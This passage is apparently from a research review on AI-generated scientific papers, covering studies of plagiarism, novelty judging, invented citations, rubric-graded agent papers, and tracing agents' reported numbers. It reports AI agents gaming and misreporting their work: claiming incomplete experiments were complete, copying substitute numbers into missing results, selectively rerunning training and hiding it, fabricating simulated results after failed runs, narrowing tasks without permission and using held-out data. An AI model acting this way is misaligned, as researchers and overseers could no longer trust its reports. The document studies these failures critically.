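The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely novel idea, to 5, for a method that matched earlier work step by step. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method was borrowed. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed, and adjusted the scores. Twelve documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, or 18 (36%) including unconfirmed cases. Only two documents received a 1. If 24% of all the ideas that passed the Stanford agent's check were unoriginal, the check caught only about one unoriginal idea in 25.

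Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors on 480 proposals written by a language model, each deliberately based on a single existing paper. They tried two language models, with and without a Semantic Scholar search, as well as OpenScholar, which searches scientific literature, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker. None was accurate enough unless it received the source paper along with the proposal. Finding the source paper among millions was therefore harder than comparing it with the proposal.

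### How firm is the 24%?

The experts examined no human-written papers, and one of the study's peer reviewers at ACL objected that this left nothing to compare the 24% with. In response, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to search old peer reviews of 990 human-written papers for complaints of this kind. The share of papers with a serious complaint ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% across four conferences.

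This is a weak comparison. The reviewers of those papers were not trying to find a source, and Gupta and Pruthi argue that experts who aren't looking for copying tend to miss it. A fair test would have mixed human-written proposals in with the AI-generated ones and given the same experts the same instructions.

The sample also includes ten published examples that Gupta had examined during exploratory work, six of which he had scored 4 or higher. Without those ten, 6 to 12 confirmed cases remain among 40 documents, or 15% to 30%. The source papers' authors lowered the experts' scores in more than half of the cases, and by two points or more in 22%. This suggests experts who presume copying overestimate it, but the corrections also make the confirmed cases more credible.

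Gupta and Pruthi consider 24% a lower bound, because more experts per document might have found more sources. That is plausible, but the instructions tended to raise the count, and 12 cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 38%. The study shows that unacknowledged reuse was common in the output of these early systems, mainly the Stanford agent, but not how much more common it was than in human work.

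### Is an old idea in new words plagiarism?

Byeongjun Park, an AI researcher at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, learned from Gupta and Pruthi that a manuscript by The AI Scientist had used methods from one of his papers without credit. The manuscript proposed a new architecture for diffusion models, whereas Park's paper was about training them. In a Nature article excerpted in Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?*, Park says he was surprised by how closely the core method resembled his own, but he did not see the manuscript as a direct copy.

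The AI Scientist's developers rejected the accusation of plagiarism and argued that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. Human authors do overlook related work, but nobody has measured how often under conditions like those of Gupta and Pruthi's study. The developers' argument concerns blame, but a method that matches an earlier one step by step isn't new, whether the system absorbed it from training data, found it in a search or arrived at it independently.

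One of the study's ACL reviewers held that a person may forget or reinvent earlier work but may not knowingly take an idea without credit. That rule is hard to apply to a language model because developers often don't publish the training data. The plagiarism researcher Debora Weber-Wulff considers the theft of an idea almost impossible to prove even among people. Gupta and Pruthi found no established scale for measuring such theft, so they wrote their own.

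The definition was still unsettled in May 2026, when researchers at Northwestern University and the US National Institutes of Health weighed several options in a commentary, *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing*. They placed the responsibility on the researchers who use AI. This is workable when a person has written the paper with some help, but a company that publishes hundreds of automated papers would need an expert to spend an hour or more on each.

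### Why experts first rated AI ideas as more novel

The Stanford agent had become known for the opposite result. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as slightly less feasible than the human experts' ideas but more novel, and the difference in novelty was statistically significant.

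The agent generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. Removing near-duplicates left about 200, and a ranking step selected the best of these. The study compared these selected ideas with ideas that people wrote for it, so it doesn't show that a typical idea from the agent was more novel than a typical human one.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the agent. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the written idea and the finished project.

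| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness (6.00 to 4.83), but lower on effectiveness after the experiments (4.13 to 4.78). *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) reports that the follow-up found AI ideas scored significantly lower than human ideas after execution. That is too strong, at least for effectiveness, because the final difference was not statistically significant when analysed per idea.

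The two studies are compatible because one had reviewers judge proposals and the other had them judge finished projects. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and an unfamiliar combination of techniques can sound both original and promising. Once a project is finished, they can see the results and hold the experiments to a higher standard. The human ideas' novelty scores barely changed, so a general effect of seeing results does not fully explain the drop for the AI ideas.

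Gupta and Pruthi's findings suggest that the first ratings may also have been high because reviewers who aren't searching for a source can mistake an old method for a new one. But the follow-up didn't test this. Its reviewers may have rated a method as less novel partly because it had disappointed them, and a one-point drop doesn't mean anyone found an earlier paper.

### Are newer models better judges of novelty?

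Studies from 2026 found serious weaknesses in language models used to judge novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared the ratings of several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, with expert ratings on a five-level scale. The best model scored 17.2 out of 100 on macro-averaged F1, which measures how well a model identifies the ideas at each level without mislabelling others. Random guessing would score about 20 if the five levels were equally common. No model correctly identified any of the ideas at the lowest level, "not novel". The models mostly chose the third and fourth levels, so a system that relied on them would seldom discard an idea.

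*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the verdicts of six newer models depended on their instructions. Each pair of ideas combined an ICLR 2026 submission that its reviewers agreed was original with either a less novel submission or an idea that a language model had generated from only the name of a research area. In some cases, a model changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs when told that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. The same change in wording improved one model's verdicts and worsened another's.

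Retrieving related papers didn't solve the problem. When the models judged single ideas in the set that included generated ones, adding five related abstracts changed their scores by −2.0 to +5.2 points on the same 100-point measure. Two tools built to check novelty, one from The AI Scientist-v2, did worse than the cheapest general-purpose model with a simple prompt.

The accuracy figures for the generated ideas depend on the assumption that each was less novel than the human idea it was paired with. A computer science professor tested this by examining 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, without knowing which ideas were human. The professor chose the human idea every time. That supports the assumption, though the generator was deliberately basic and can't represent the best current systems. The instability doesn't depend on this assumption, since two opposite verdicts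 on the same pair can't both be right.

The problem extends beyond machine learning. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) asked 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI ideas derived from their own papers. Automated judges' ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists'. A model trained on the scientists' ratings matched them considerably better, but these scientists favoured ideas similar to their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Training a judge on such ratings could therefore make it score familiar ideas higher.

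*The AI Scientist-v2* acknowledges that its system struggles to produce novel, high-impact hypotheses. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment from November 2026 with newer agents. In twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. They also produced few new ideas, although they reliably found mistakes when they ran the code. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reports that the research was rigorous but less novel than human work. Most of the experiments involved small, openly available language models, so the result provides little evidence about what such agents could discover in other fields.

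### Invented references

Checking a paper for references to sources that don't exist is much easier than checking it for ideas reused without credit. A reader can search for each cited title, but the real source of an uncredited idea is missing from the reference list.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked references in all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three leading language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, including their workshops. These were ordinary conference papers, not a collection of AI-generated ones. Software extracted about 740,000 references, selected those that appeared to cite work from these conferences or a large preprint server, and compared the cited titles with several databases. It flagged 2,950 papers, which the researchers checked by hand.

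Researchers found at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software checked only some references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

Only one flagged paper in ten contained an invented reference, but the share rose to 77% among papers with at least four flags. Many flags came from errors in reading the PDF or matching titles. Without a similar manual check, nobody can tell how many of the references flagged at Agents4Science were invented.

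Sakai and colleagues warn that a reference to a nonexistent paper doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the paper containing it, or even that the authors used one. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, listed a nonexistent paper on jailbreaking as having appeared at ACL 2024, and more than one published paper cited it. An author could have copied the entry by hand or imported it with reference-management software. Such a reference does show that the author never opened the cited paper. Sakai and colleagues recommend automatic checks before submission and corrections afterwards, and oppose immediate penalties. Automated research systems that take references from the same databases can also pick up and spread these false entries.

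## Do AI-written papers meet the standard of the experts who set the question?

Most of the systems in these audits chose their own ideas, so a weak paper could come from a poor idea, poor work or both. In three evaluations from 2026, specialists set the question or the standard before the work began. The researchers tested newer, general-purpose agents, which are language models that run commands, look at the results and decide what to do next.

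### Problems and conditions from working scientists

For the benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics, materials science and quantum computing. Most of the scientists work or have worked at US national laboratories. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, so the AI agents had no answer to look up. About half of the proposals are open questions, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer them.

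Each scientist also stated what a follow-up would have to achieve to be worth publishing. Claude Opus 5 expanded these statements into detailed instructions and a rubric, a list of specific questions for grading the paper. The scientists then corrected the documents line by line, making 112 edits. The agents' instructions included every condition in the rubric, so the difficulty was in meeting those conditions.

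The integrity condition prohibits fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, every number in the paper must match an entry in the logs. Completeness means the agent has supplied everything needed for grading, such as a dated plan written before the test runs and a record of what it tried. Sufficiency means the work achieves what the scientist asked for. Under strict grading, a paper meets a condition only if it passes every rubric item for that condition. A more lenient version requires 90% of the items.

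Nine agents each wrote a paper on all 15 problems. They had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, a server with eight powerful graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times, and an item passed if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable.

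### No paper met all three conditions

The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers met each condition under strict grading, with the number under 90% grading in brackets.

| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) |
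| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | 0 (0) each | 0 (0) each | 0 (0) each |

114 papers failed on integrity. The paper and its code did not match in 90 cases, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 papers reported work that the agent had not done. In 23 cases, the agent had used held-out data during development. A number that contradicts the logs may be invented or may be a real value from the wrong run, and a wrong description of the code may be a mistake. Lee and colleagues therefore go further than the rubric can show when they call the failing papers "not honest".

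Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It also met the standard for integrity but did not achieve what the scientist had asked for. Files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 papers. Some of these failures are clerical, but 120 papers also fell short of the method requirements, 104 had inadequate analysis, and 83 missed the scientific targets.

### From a failed test to a finished paper

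Claude Opus 4.8 found a serious problem while working on its paper about laser beams, but still finished the paper. When two beams cross in a plasma, one can pass energy to the other, and a magnetic field changes the amount. The scientist who set the question wanted to know where an existing theory of this process stops matching detailed simulations, and which of the theory's assumptions fails first.

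The agent ran its simulations at a reduced scale, with half the interaction length. Under its plan, this was acceptable if the results came within 30% of the published ones at four points, but they did so at only two. At the worst point, the normalised energy transfer was 0.055, which is 81% below the published 0.286.

The agent explained that the magnetic field rotates the beam's polarization and that this rotation builds up with distance, so a shorter path gives a different result. It then wrote that the correct test was whether the theory predicted the reduced simulations. Three of the four points passed this new test, and the fourth was off by 49%.

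The explanation may well be right, but it is also a reason not to rely on the shortened simulations. The new test is a poor replacement because it depends on the theory whose limits the study was meant to find. The agent reported the failed test in the paper but treated the matter as settled.

Another passage contradicted the agent's own results. In the simulations that varied the beams' intensity, the results clearly disagreed with theory in only one case, at low intensity, where the signal was too weak to rise above the noise. The agent noted this correctly, but then wrote in a draft that the disagreement occurred at eight times that intensity and was caused by one beam running low on energy.

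Near the end, the agent ran what it called a comprehensive verification. A script checked for missing files, confirmed that the plan had not changed, and counted the tests that had passed and the simulations that had ended without an error. The agent reported that all the checks had passed, but they did not include the failed comparison with the published simulations. Like all of Opus 4.8's papers, this one failed both on integrity and on what the scientist had asked for.

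### What went wrong during the runs

Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 agent runs by hand. In 58 of them, the agent accepted its own work too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but the program took its list from the same faulty schedule, so it reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned runs had never started.

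In 34 runs, the agent identified a requirement it had missed but didn't go back to meet it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, Sol noted that the method also did worse than the baseline on three other materials, then wrote the paper around these results. A well-documented negative result can be good science, but the scientist had asked for a better method, and Sol could have started again with a different approach.

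In 21 runs, the agent narrowed the task without permission. One agent had to test a quantum algorithm on several benchmarks but skipped some of the most computationally demanding experiments. It argued that the results would be identical to those of another method, and its code copied that method's numbers into the missing entries. The agent noted this in a log but later reported that all the experiments were complete.

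Agents don't seem to have done better when they ran longer. Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and found no relation between running time and the share of rubric items passed. But harder problems may take longer, which could hide a benefit from the extra work.

### Papers graded by researchers who had studied the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without access to the paper, and one or more of the paper's authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to use models that make predictions from tables to detect when new data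 differ from the data a model was built for.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for graphics processors. The researchers added the last of the six days after both agents finished early with papers that the agents' own reviews rated as weak rejects. The researchers also asked for a rewrite because the first versions were very hard to read.

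The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 (a rejection), and the data-shift paper scored 1 (a strong rejection). David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the persona paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre". The agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits, trained on a small dataset without justifying it, and used a measure that might be circular. He thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

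Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected mainly to the reasoning in the other paper. The agent had tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper also added little to earlier work. Both reviewers complained that the important points were hard to find in the writing. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they exceeded its nine-page limit.

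The two reviewers thought the agents had begun well, with good literature reviews and hypotheses similar to their own early ones. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their computing environments almost entirely without help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed other colleagues beforehand, and most had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the agents abandoned good ideas after weak tests. They started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tried them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when those tests failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after about five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, despite having more than 100 hours left.

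Self-review showed both agents that their papers were not good enough. In fifteen rounds, the reviewing model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The AI reviews were milder than the human verdicts and listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, so the agents treated all the faults as about equally important. Kirgis and colleagues think better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change their approach.

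### Did the agents misrepresent their work?

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no attempt to strengthen a conclusion by hiding or distorting results. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case. These findings seem to conflict with *Into the Unknown*, where all 15 papers by the same model failed on integrity.

The difference probably comes mostly from what each group counted as a failure. Lee and colleagues failed a paper if it misdescribed its code or method, even if the error did not make the results look better. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, and they had also told the main agents to double-check their helpers' work. They examined only two finished papers closely, so they could also have missed errors that a detailed rubric would catch.

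### A human discovery as the yardstick

The research group Epoch AI gave agents the harder task of inventing a method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. It is hard to tell from a single score which part of an attempt was wrong, so SDPO also uses written feedback, such as a program's error message, to create a more detailed learning signal.

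Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to match the SDPO method without having seen it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. However, it slowed training considerably, and adjusting for that and excluding improvements outside the task's scope reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

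The agents' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score, a form of post-hoc selection. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length while barely acknowledging the existing work they built on.

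These records are stronger evidence of intent than anything in Luo and colleagues' experiments, because both agents had recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. But Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the reason, readers of the write-ups could not have known how much of the reported gain was due to chance.

The same models can do much better when the goal is a number they can keep improving. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that Fable 5 cut the steps needed from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record was 2,600, so Fable 5 closed about 82% of the gap. But it combined techniques similar to published ones, and no model in the contest produced a fundamentally new method.

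### Was the grading too severe?

A paper that has to meet many conditions is very likely to fail under strict grading. GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the rubric items that concerned the scientists' requests. If it had an independent 84% chance of passing each such item, it would pass all the items on a 30-item rubric only about 0.5% of the time. Each item also needs the highest rating to pass, so a real but modest improvement can fail.

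The 90% grading partly addresses this objection. Under that grading, at most eight of the 135 papers could have met all three conditions: four by GPT-6 Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol. The number passing on integrity would rise only from 21 to 31. A strict rule is also more reasonable for integrity than for the other conditions, because one invented result can invalidate a paper's conclusion.

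To check the grading, Lee and colleagues had scientists read papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written which. The automated judge's grades matched all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, and 83% of their comments on major weaknesses that the rubrics covered. Where they differed, the judge had passed something that a scientist criticised, so it was sometimes too lenient. The comparison can't show how often the judge was too harsh, because it covered only things the scientists had criticised, and a judge that failed everything would have matched all of their comments.

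GPT-6 Astra's lead should be interpreted with some caution because the model was also the judge. Lee and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a second judge, but its verdicts on whole papers changed more often on regrading than GPT-6 Astra's did.

### Would human papers have passed?

None of the three studies tested human work the same way. Many good published papers would probably fail the completeness condition in *Into the Unknown*, since few researchers supply a dated plan and a log of every training run. Some of the scientific targets may also be impossible for anyone to meet. The scientists proposed directions that nobody had yet published, so they couldn't be sure, for instance, that the better method they asked for exists.

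Epoch AI compared the agents with SDPO, a successful human discovery that most researchers with 3,000 hours of computing time would probably not have matched. The study shows that the agents fell well short of that standard, but not that they did worse than a typical researcher would have.

The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some members of the core team had also publicly doubted that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias. These influences could have lowered the scores, but they can't explain the use of artificial test data or the conclusion, based on a few failed signals, that none could work.

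A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same instructions and resources, then mix their papers with the agents' before grading. This would make the completeness and sufficiency results much easier to interpret. The integrity results matter even without this comparison, because readers need a paper's numbers to match its experiments no matter who wrote the paper.

### Small samples and newer models

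With only 15 papers per agent, the differences between agents are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes on integrity runs from about 45% to 92%, and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol's six runs from about 16% to 68%. An agent with no fully successful papers out of 15 could still have a true success rate of up to about 22%. The other two studies are even smaller, with two research questions in one and a single human method in the other.

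Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether the first result depended on the model or the software around it. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little to test a promising one properly. It did find a dataset with real changes to test its method on, but again made no new contribution. The similar outcome makes it less likely that the model or the software alone caused the failure, though this was only one more run.

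Newer models do better in *Into the Unknown*. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 60% of the items on the scientists' requests, Opus 5 67% and Opus 5.5 80%. Opus 5.5 was also the only Claude model with papers that passed on integrity. If this trend continues, the best agents may soon describe their work accurately in most papers. Their progress towards a result that satisfies the scientist is harder to predict, because no paper has yet passed every item.

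In Epoch AI's study, part of the newer models' advantage came from memory. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It searched the code it was given for "SDPO" and rebuilt part of the method without crediting the source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Knowing the idea was not enough for either model to match the original.

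Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's tasks, which range from graphic design to planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard for employees in a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These tasks are not research papers, so they provide only indirect evidence of how the latest models would do on the scientists' problems.

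## Are unsupported numbers invented or taken from the wrong experiment?

A number in an AI-generated paper can lack support in the run artifacts because it was fabricated or misattributed. No run produced a fabricated number. A misattributed number came from a run, but the paper reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Beel and colleagues found wrong numbers in manuscripts from the first AI Scientist but did not distinguish fabricated numbers from misattributed ones.

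"Fabrication" became the common description after Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported in *MLR-Bench* that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases.

### What the 80% counted

MLR-Bench contains 201 research tasks drawn from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences. Language models wrote ideas and proposals for all 201, but the researchers chose only ten tasks for the experiments, which they gave to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% figure represents eight of those ten tasks and has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

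Two language models, acting as judges with access to the code and logs, found that the reported results in the eight cases came from synthetic or placeholder data. The researchers traced one case through the logs and found that the experiment had failed to run, and that the agent had then generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure. According to Chen and colleagues, agents did this even when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

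The 80% figure doesn't distinguish between the two problems that "fabricated or invalid" covers. One is an invented result, as when a script draws random numbers around a chosen accuracy. The other is a real measurement of something the paper doesn't describe, as when a script runs the real method on artificial data because the intended dataset was missing.

*FABSCORE*, a later study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues with the same first author, defines fabrication even more broadly, as any mismatch between a paper and what its code does or produces. A coding agent checked 6,978 results from 144 AI-generated papers and classed 21.2% as fabricated. A language model then sorted these cases by cause. It attributed about 40% to simulated, hard-coded or artificial values used in place of a real dataset or part of the experiment, and most of the others to faults such as a wrongly programmed formula,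 steps in a different order, or a number that conflicted with the stored logs.

### Tracing 256 numbers by hand

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many unsupported numbers agents invent and how many they misattribute. They used the 135 papers from *Into the Unknown*, 114 of which had failed on integrity. Each paper comes with the agent's working directory, so a reader can look for the source of any number.

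The audit began with an automated judge's 540 judgments, four for each paper. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers traced to recorded results. Typical failures were claiming 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had used nine. Papers failed only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values and 5% of those for selective reporting.

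Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the failures came mostly from mismatches between the paper and the work, and that papers almost never failed checks for overt cheating, including test-set leakage. The claim about leakage is too strong, because Lee and colleagues found that agents had used held-out data during development in 23 of the same papers. The judge may also have missed some selective reporting, because omitted runs don't always leave a clear record.

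Two members of the research team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that a results file gave the same value for the quantity the paper described. The other 53 were unsupported. For 47 of these, the files gave the value only for something else. The last six did not appear as results anywhere in the files, but the agent may have quoted them from earlier literature or calculated them without saving them.

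The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had confirmed. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to something else.

| Reported in the paper | Value in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different ablation |
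| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity |
| An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw input | An error of 0.1437 for a different method |
| An average error over three random seeds | The error for one seed, or a different kind of error |
| A factor of 1.57 for extra operations in a quantum circuit | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

The labels are fairly consistent. The two annotators agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, although the first annotator had revised four labels after a check against the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 75% stayed the same and the rest all moved towards "wrong source", so the original labels may have slightly favoured the agents.

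### Why finding a number in the files proves little

Automatically searching the agent's files for each reported number can miss unsupported results. One paper in the sample reported a result of 0.1000 for a method that reconstructs data from raw sensor readings. The value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, so it would have passed. But the closest match was a configuration setting, and the annotators found no entry that gave 0.1000 as the result described.

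This simple search found a match for 87% of the unsupported numbers in one part of the sample and 95% in the other. The files contain so many values that a match means little. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed this by shifting reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

That result also weakens the study's main finding. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and these matched the files by chance as often as the altered numbers did, about 47 would have appeared in the files. The annotators labelled the same number, 47, "wrong source".

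Coincidence probably doesn't explain all the matches. In most of the patterns that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, the matching value measured something closely related, and only a few matches came from unrelated lines such as timers. But related measurements often have similar values, so they produce more accidental matches. To measure how often chance alone leads to the label "wrong source", the annotators could have labelled some altered numbers without knowing which ones were altered. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that agents misattribute numbers, but the true share could be well below four in five.

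The labelled sample also excludes whole numbers, because most are counts, years or settings. It therefore misses claims that overstate how much work the agent did, such as reporting 400 training passes when it ran 320.

### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker to test whether a number belongs to the result described, using fixed rules and no language model. The checker extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, and evaluates those with at least two significant digits. For each number, it records the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

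The checker then searches the files that the agent's programs wrote, such as logs and tables of results, and treats any value that rounds to the reported number as a candidate source. It ignores code, notes and copies of the paper, since a number the agent wrote itself isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It also excludes large blocks of raw data, which are unlikely to be the source of a summary result.

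Each candidate receives a context score:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the candidate's label and file path. The numerator is the number of words they share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, general labels that overlap with almost anything. If C has eight words, E has five and they share three, the two sets have ten different words between them, and the score is 3/(√10 · √8), or about 0.34.

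A high score can still arise by chance in a file full of similar entries, so the checker repeats the search with ten decoys. These are false values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below the reported number in its last decimal place. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + 10)

The checker certifies a number if its best context score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. The real number must score higher than all ten decoys, because a single tie raises p from 1/11 to 2/11 (about 0.18).

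One paper gave the entropy of a quantum system as 0.8749 bits. The best candidate was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. The configuration setting that matched 0.1000 scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker did not certify that number.

The context score separates traceable numbers from misattributed ones. Adding it raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. The decoy test didn't raise that share further, but it cut the checker's acceptance rate for deliberately altered numbers from 18.9% to 1.3%.

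### What "certified" and "not certified" mean

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and annotators had labelled 78 of these traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling any numbers. On papers drawn after they finished developing the checker, it was correct on 27 of 29 numbers.

This precision comes with low coverage. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that the checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in the papers. Rejecting all 126 labelled numbers that it didn't certify would have caught 46 unsupported numbers but also discarded 80 traceable ones.

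The checker missed some traceable numbers because their sentences reported several results at once, which reduced the overlap between the words around each number and the words in its source. It missed others because neighbouring values in a dense grid had nearly identical labels, or because a log line with a general description scored higher than the true source.

When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the annotators, it recognised far more of the traceable numbers (95%). But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. On the 129 labelled numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

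The checker finished checking 99 papers that contained suitable numbers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, although the automated judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge examined only about two or three points on number traceability per paper, so Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the rest. Miyai and colleagues similarly found that Jr. AI Scientist's invented results tended to appear in ablations and extra analyses instead of the main results.

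### Numbers invented before they reach the files

The checker can certify a number that was invented. One paper submitted to Agents4Science reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that the evaluation script set a base rate of 0.85 and added random noise. If such a script saves its output under a clear label, the checker can certify the number, and it would count as traceable under the annotators' rules.

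The four-in-five estimate therefore covers only errors made between the results files and the paper. It excludes much of what Chen, Xiong and colleagues found in MLR-Bench, where results were invented during the experiment itself. Such invention seems to have been rare in *Into the Unknown*, since Lee and colleagues found hard-coded results in only two of the 135 papers. But they had already downloaded the code and data the agents needed, which removed one common reason to make results up.

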